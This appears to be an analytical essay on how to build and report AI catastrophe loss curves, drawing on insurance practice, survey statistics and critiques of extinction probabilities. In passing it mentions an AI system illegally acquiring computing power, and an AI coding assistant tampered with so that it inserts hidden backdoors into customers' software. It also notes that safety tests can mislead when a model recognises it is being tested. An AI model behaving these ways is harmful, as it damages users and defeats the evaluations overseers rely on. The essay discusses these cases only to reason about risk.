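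An earthquake model can leave out an event, such as a rupture on an unmapped fault, or a kind of damage from events it includes, such as liquefaction. An AI curve can have both kinds of gap. It might leave out a government order to withdraw a model, or include the order but leave out the mistakes firms make when they rush to switch to an unfamiliar substitute.

Earthquake models may now have another gap. In a supershear earthquake, the break travels along the fault faster than the shear waves it produces, which creates a shock front like a sonic boom. Wedmore and Sturgeon (2026), in *Supershear Earthquakes*, write that no catastrophe model used by insurers includes this effect. They attribute to it up to 66% of insured losses from major earthquakes in the past ten years. But in their list of eight earthquakes, those they class as supershear account for about 34% of the losses, or 58% with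 one uncertain case.

Wedmore and Sturgeon tested how much the gap matters by multiplying the losses from a random 36% of the large Californian earthquakes of the relevant type. For a typical insurer, the average annual loss rose by about 5% or less, and the 1-in-200-year loss by 5% to 10%. The 1-in-500-year loss rose by 30% to 60% each time they doubled the multiplier. A curve can therefore pass every check on ordinary losses and still miss something that dominates the tail.

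Modellers should say how much they leave out. Verisk reports that its models cover the events behind 94% of insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025, and that including the rest would raise the curve slightly. No one can calculate such a percentage for AI losses that have never happened, but a reader can ask for an old version of the curve and compare it with what happened next. If the May 2026 version included no event like the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that June, the current version probably has similar gaps.

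Earlier versions of a curve also show how stable its results are. Verisk's 1-in-100-year loss rose 67%, from $285bn in its 2021 report to $477bn in 2026. Growth in insured property of about 7% a year would alone have raised it by roughly 40%. Most of the rest presumably comes from new models, wider coverage and better data, although the risk itself may also have grown.

### Uncertain losses and uncertain probabilities

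A chart can look like a loss severity distribution but show an analyst's uncertainty about how likely one catastrophe is. The horizontal axis of a loss severity distribution gives the size of the loss. If the axis instead gives possible probabilities, such as 1%, 5% or 20%, the chart describes an endpoint scenario, even if it has thousands of points, because every point refers to the same catastrophe.

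One calculation used a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, who estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to an out-of-control AI system permanently disempowering humanity. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, while around 5% were at least 50%. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. Multiplying the typical answers for each step, without allowing for uncertainty, gave 18.7%.

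The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and it lies much closer to the smaller number when the two are far apart. Suppose a catastrophe has a 25% chance if AI turns out to be hard to control and a 0.1% chance if it turns out to be easy, and both cases are equally likely. The geometric mean is 1.6%, but the catastrophe will happen with a probability of

½ × 25% + ½ × 0.1% = 12.6%,

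which is the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean. If the catastrophe costs $100bn, an insurer that charges $1.6bn for covering it will lose about $11bn on average. Someone deciding whether to pay for protection therefore needs the arithmetic mean. In the survey calculation it was close to 15%, so the calculation is not good evidence that the overall risk is low.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on the most optimistic answers. Lowering the 0.1% in the example to 0.001% would cut the geometric mean from 1.6% to 0.16% but would hardly change the arithmetic mean. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so zeros in the survey were replaced with 1%.

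Some forecasters defend the geometric mean for combining several people's opinions about one probability, which is a different task from averaging over possible worlds. The spread of the 5,000 results suggests that research into whether people could contain a misbehaving system might reveal which kind of world we live in. But the calculation draws each of the six estimates separately, as if they were unrelated. Keeping each person's answers together would probably raise the arithmetic mean.

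An analyst who has drawn a family of exceedance curves to show this uncertainty may still need a single curve. That curve should show the arithmetic mean of the family's probabilities at each loss size. If two equally likely curves put the chance of a loss above $500bn at 2% and 0.1% respectively, the combined curve should put it at 1.05%.

### The case against publishing numbers

Some critics think no amount of checking could justify some probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways to justify a forecast. Car insurers use similar past events, but nothing in the past resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers use theory to forecast asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. The third way is personal judgement, which varies widely between forecasters.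 In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

They also argue that a good track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with the Brier score.

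Those numbers are so high partly because only one event in a hundred in the thought experiment has a true probability below 1%. If the test included only rare events, 300 independent forecasts of 1% with no event would already suggest exaggeration, since that would happen only about 5% of the time if 1% were right. But nobody can test a forecaster on 300 independent extinction risks, so the argument holds for the case that Narayanan and Kapoor care about. It is much weaker for losses of $1m or $100m, which happen often enough for a forecaster to build a record.

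Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds, because a government that restricts open AI models burdens people and owes them a better reason than a guess. They do not object to private companies using such forecasts.

A more mathematical objection, made in 2026, is that unprecedented catastrophes have no canonical probability, meaning one that all reasonable scientific approaches would converge on as evidence comes in. Measurements of an asteroid's path move everyone towards the same estimate, even if no asteroid of that size has ever hit the Earth. For AI, however, the evidence so far may fit a theory in which disaster is the default about as well as a theory in which institutions cope. Updating by Bayes' theorem then barely changes anyone's estimate, so people who began at 50% and 1% stay near those figures. New evidence can even move their estimates further apart. If a model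 finds thousands of software flaws, one person may see it as a more dangerous attacker and another as a better defender.

The definition of the event adds to the difficulty. If doom means that humanity permanently loses its potential, no one could confirm at any particular time that it had happened, because people might still recover later.

Critics of this view reply that ordinary evidence about algorithms, economics and politics bears on the question, even if people are slow to agree on what it means. The view also doesn't apply to most of a loss curve. People could check whether AI losses reach $50bn in a given year, at least if they agreed on how to count them, and theories that disagree about extinction may also predict different numbers of such losses. The proposed remedy would help too. Rival camps could agree in advance on warning signs, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100m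 of computing power, and on how each sign should change their estimates.

Insurers can limit what they owe without settling any of this. The reinsurer Gen Re gives the example of an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies that pay up to $2m each and bring in $150m a year. About 200 customers a year have ordinary incidents that cost $250,000 on average, so the insurer can price those. Then 4,000 customers turn out to use the same AI coding assistant, and someone tampers with its model so that it puts a hidden backdoor into their software. No record gives a probability for this event, but the insurer can calculate that it would pay at most 4,000 × $2m, or $8bn. If the policies pay at most $100,000 each for such an event, the maximum falls to $400m, whatever the probability.

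The cap protects the insurer, but the customers could still lose the other $7.6bn. A government can't remove the loss by contract, so a cap is less useful to it.

### Implicit numbers

A decision still depends on a probability even if nobody states one. Gen Re's insurer, for example, still has to choose a premium after capping its losses at $400m. If it sets aside $4m a year for the event, it breaks even on average only if the yearly chance is 1% or less. Setting aside nothing would mean pricing the event as impossible.

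Governments are in the same position. Suppose a safety programme costs $1bn a year and would halve the annual chance of a $10tn loss. Judged by average losses, the programme is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it because the chance is unknowable makes the same choice as one confident that the chance is below 0.02%.

This reply is a strong argument against treating an unknown risk as zero, but it doesn't show that anyone has a precise probability in mind. Accepting the programme is consistent with any chance above 0.02%, and a government might accept it just because it wants to avoid the worst outcome. The reply also doesn't justify publishing a guess such as 3%. Publishing the break-even probability is often better. People who put the yearly chance at 0.1% and at 5% can agree that the programme is worth buying, and they can argue about the size of the loss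 and the programme's effect, for which there may be more evidence.

### Stress tests and bounds

R-BED, Srivastava's method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, allows value at risk and expected shortfall only "where a defensible loss distribution exists". Otherwise, the analyst reports stress scenarios and bounds rather than inventing a tail figure. As with incidents of unknown cost, any remaining risk is "never silently zero".

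A stress test checks whether an organisation could survive a severe but plausible loss, such as the failure of a model that all its departments use. Srivastava requires at least one for every severe or irreversible consequence and for any system with authority to act at scale, even if the expected loss is low. But the results depend on who picks the scenario. A bank may pass a test of a two-day outage but fail one in which its substitute provider also goes down. Without probabilities, stress tests also can't show which of two dangers deserves more money.

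When evidence is limited, an analyst can report bounds instead of assuming more than the evidence supports. Suppose one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 2% of the time. If nobody has shown that they are independent, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and a cautious analyst uses 10%.

Tests without a failure also put an upper bound on the failure rate. According to Srivastava, 299 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.1%. This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which may not hold if a model can tell it is being tested. A company could run 2,995 trials of a refund agent in a day, but it would take 2,995 years without a disaster to show in the same way that the yearly chance of one is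 below 0.1%.

Srivastava does not say what makes a distribution defensible, but the four checks suggest a practical test. The analyst can publish the curve up to the largest loss for which records or independent teams give some support and the result remains usable when the main assumptions change. Above that point, the report should give stress losses and bounds, and mark the probability as "not estimated". It should also leave out any average over the worst years, because that average would depend on the missing part of the curve. The report could still give an average that counts only the first $50bn of each loss, which would be enough for an insurer whose contracts cover losses only up to that amount.

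### A checklist for reporting

Anyone who publishes an AI loss curve should:

- State whose losses it counts, in what unit, over what period and against what baseline.
- State whether each probability refers to the year's total loss or its largest single loss.
- Compare the predicted number of small losses with at least one year of records, and give the loss size above which no useful records exist.
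- Show results from another team, and list the data and experts that both teams used. If there was no other team, say so.
- Name the assumption that moves the 1-in-200-year loss most, and give the result for its lowest and highest defensible values.
- List the events and kinds of damage that the curve leaves out, and keep old versions so that readers can see what earlier lists missed.
- Show uncertainty about the probabilities as a range around the curve, and use the arithmetic mean for any single curve.
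- Stop the curve where the evidence stops, and give stress losses and bounds beyond that point.
- Give the break-even probability for any decision that depends on the part without an estimate.
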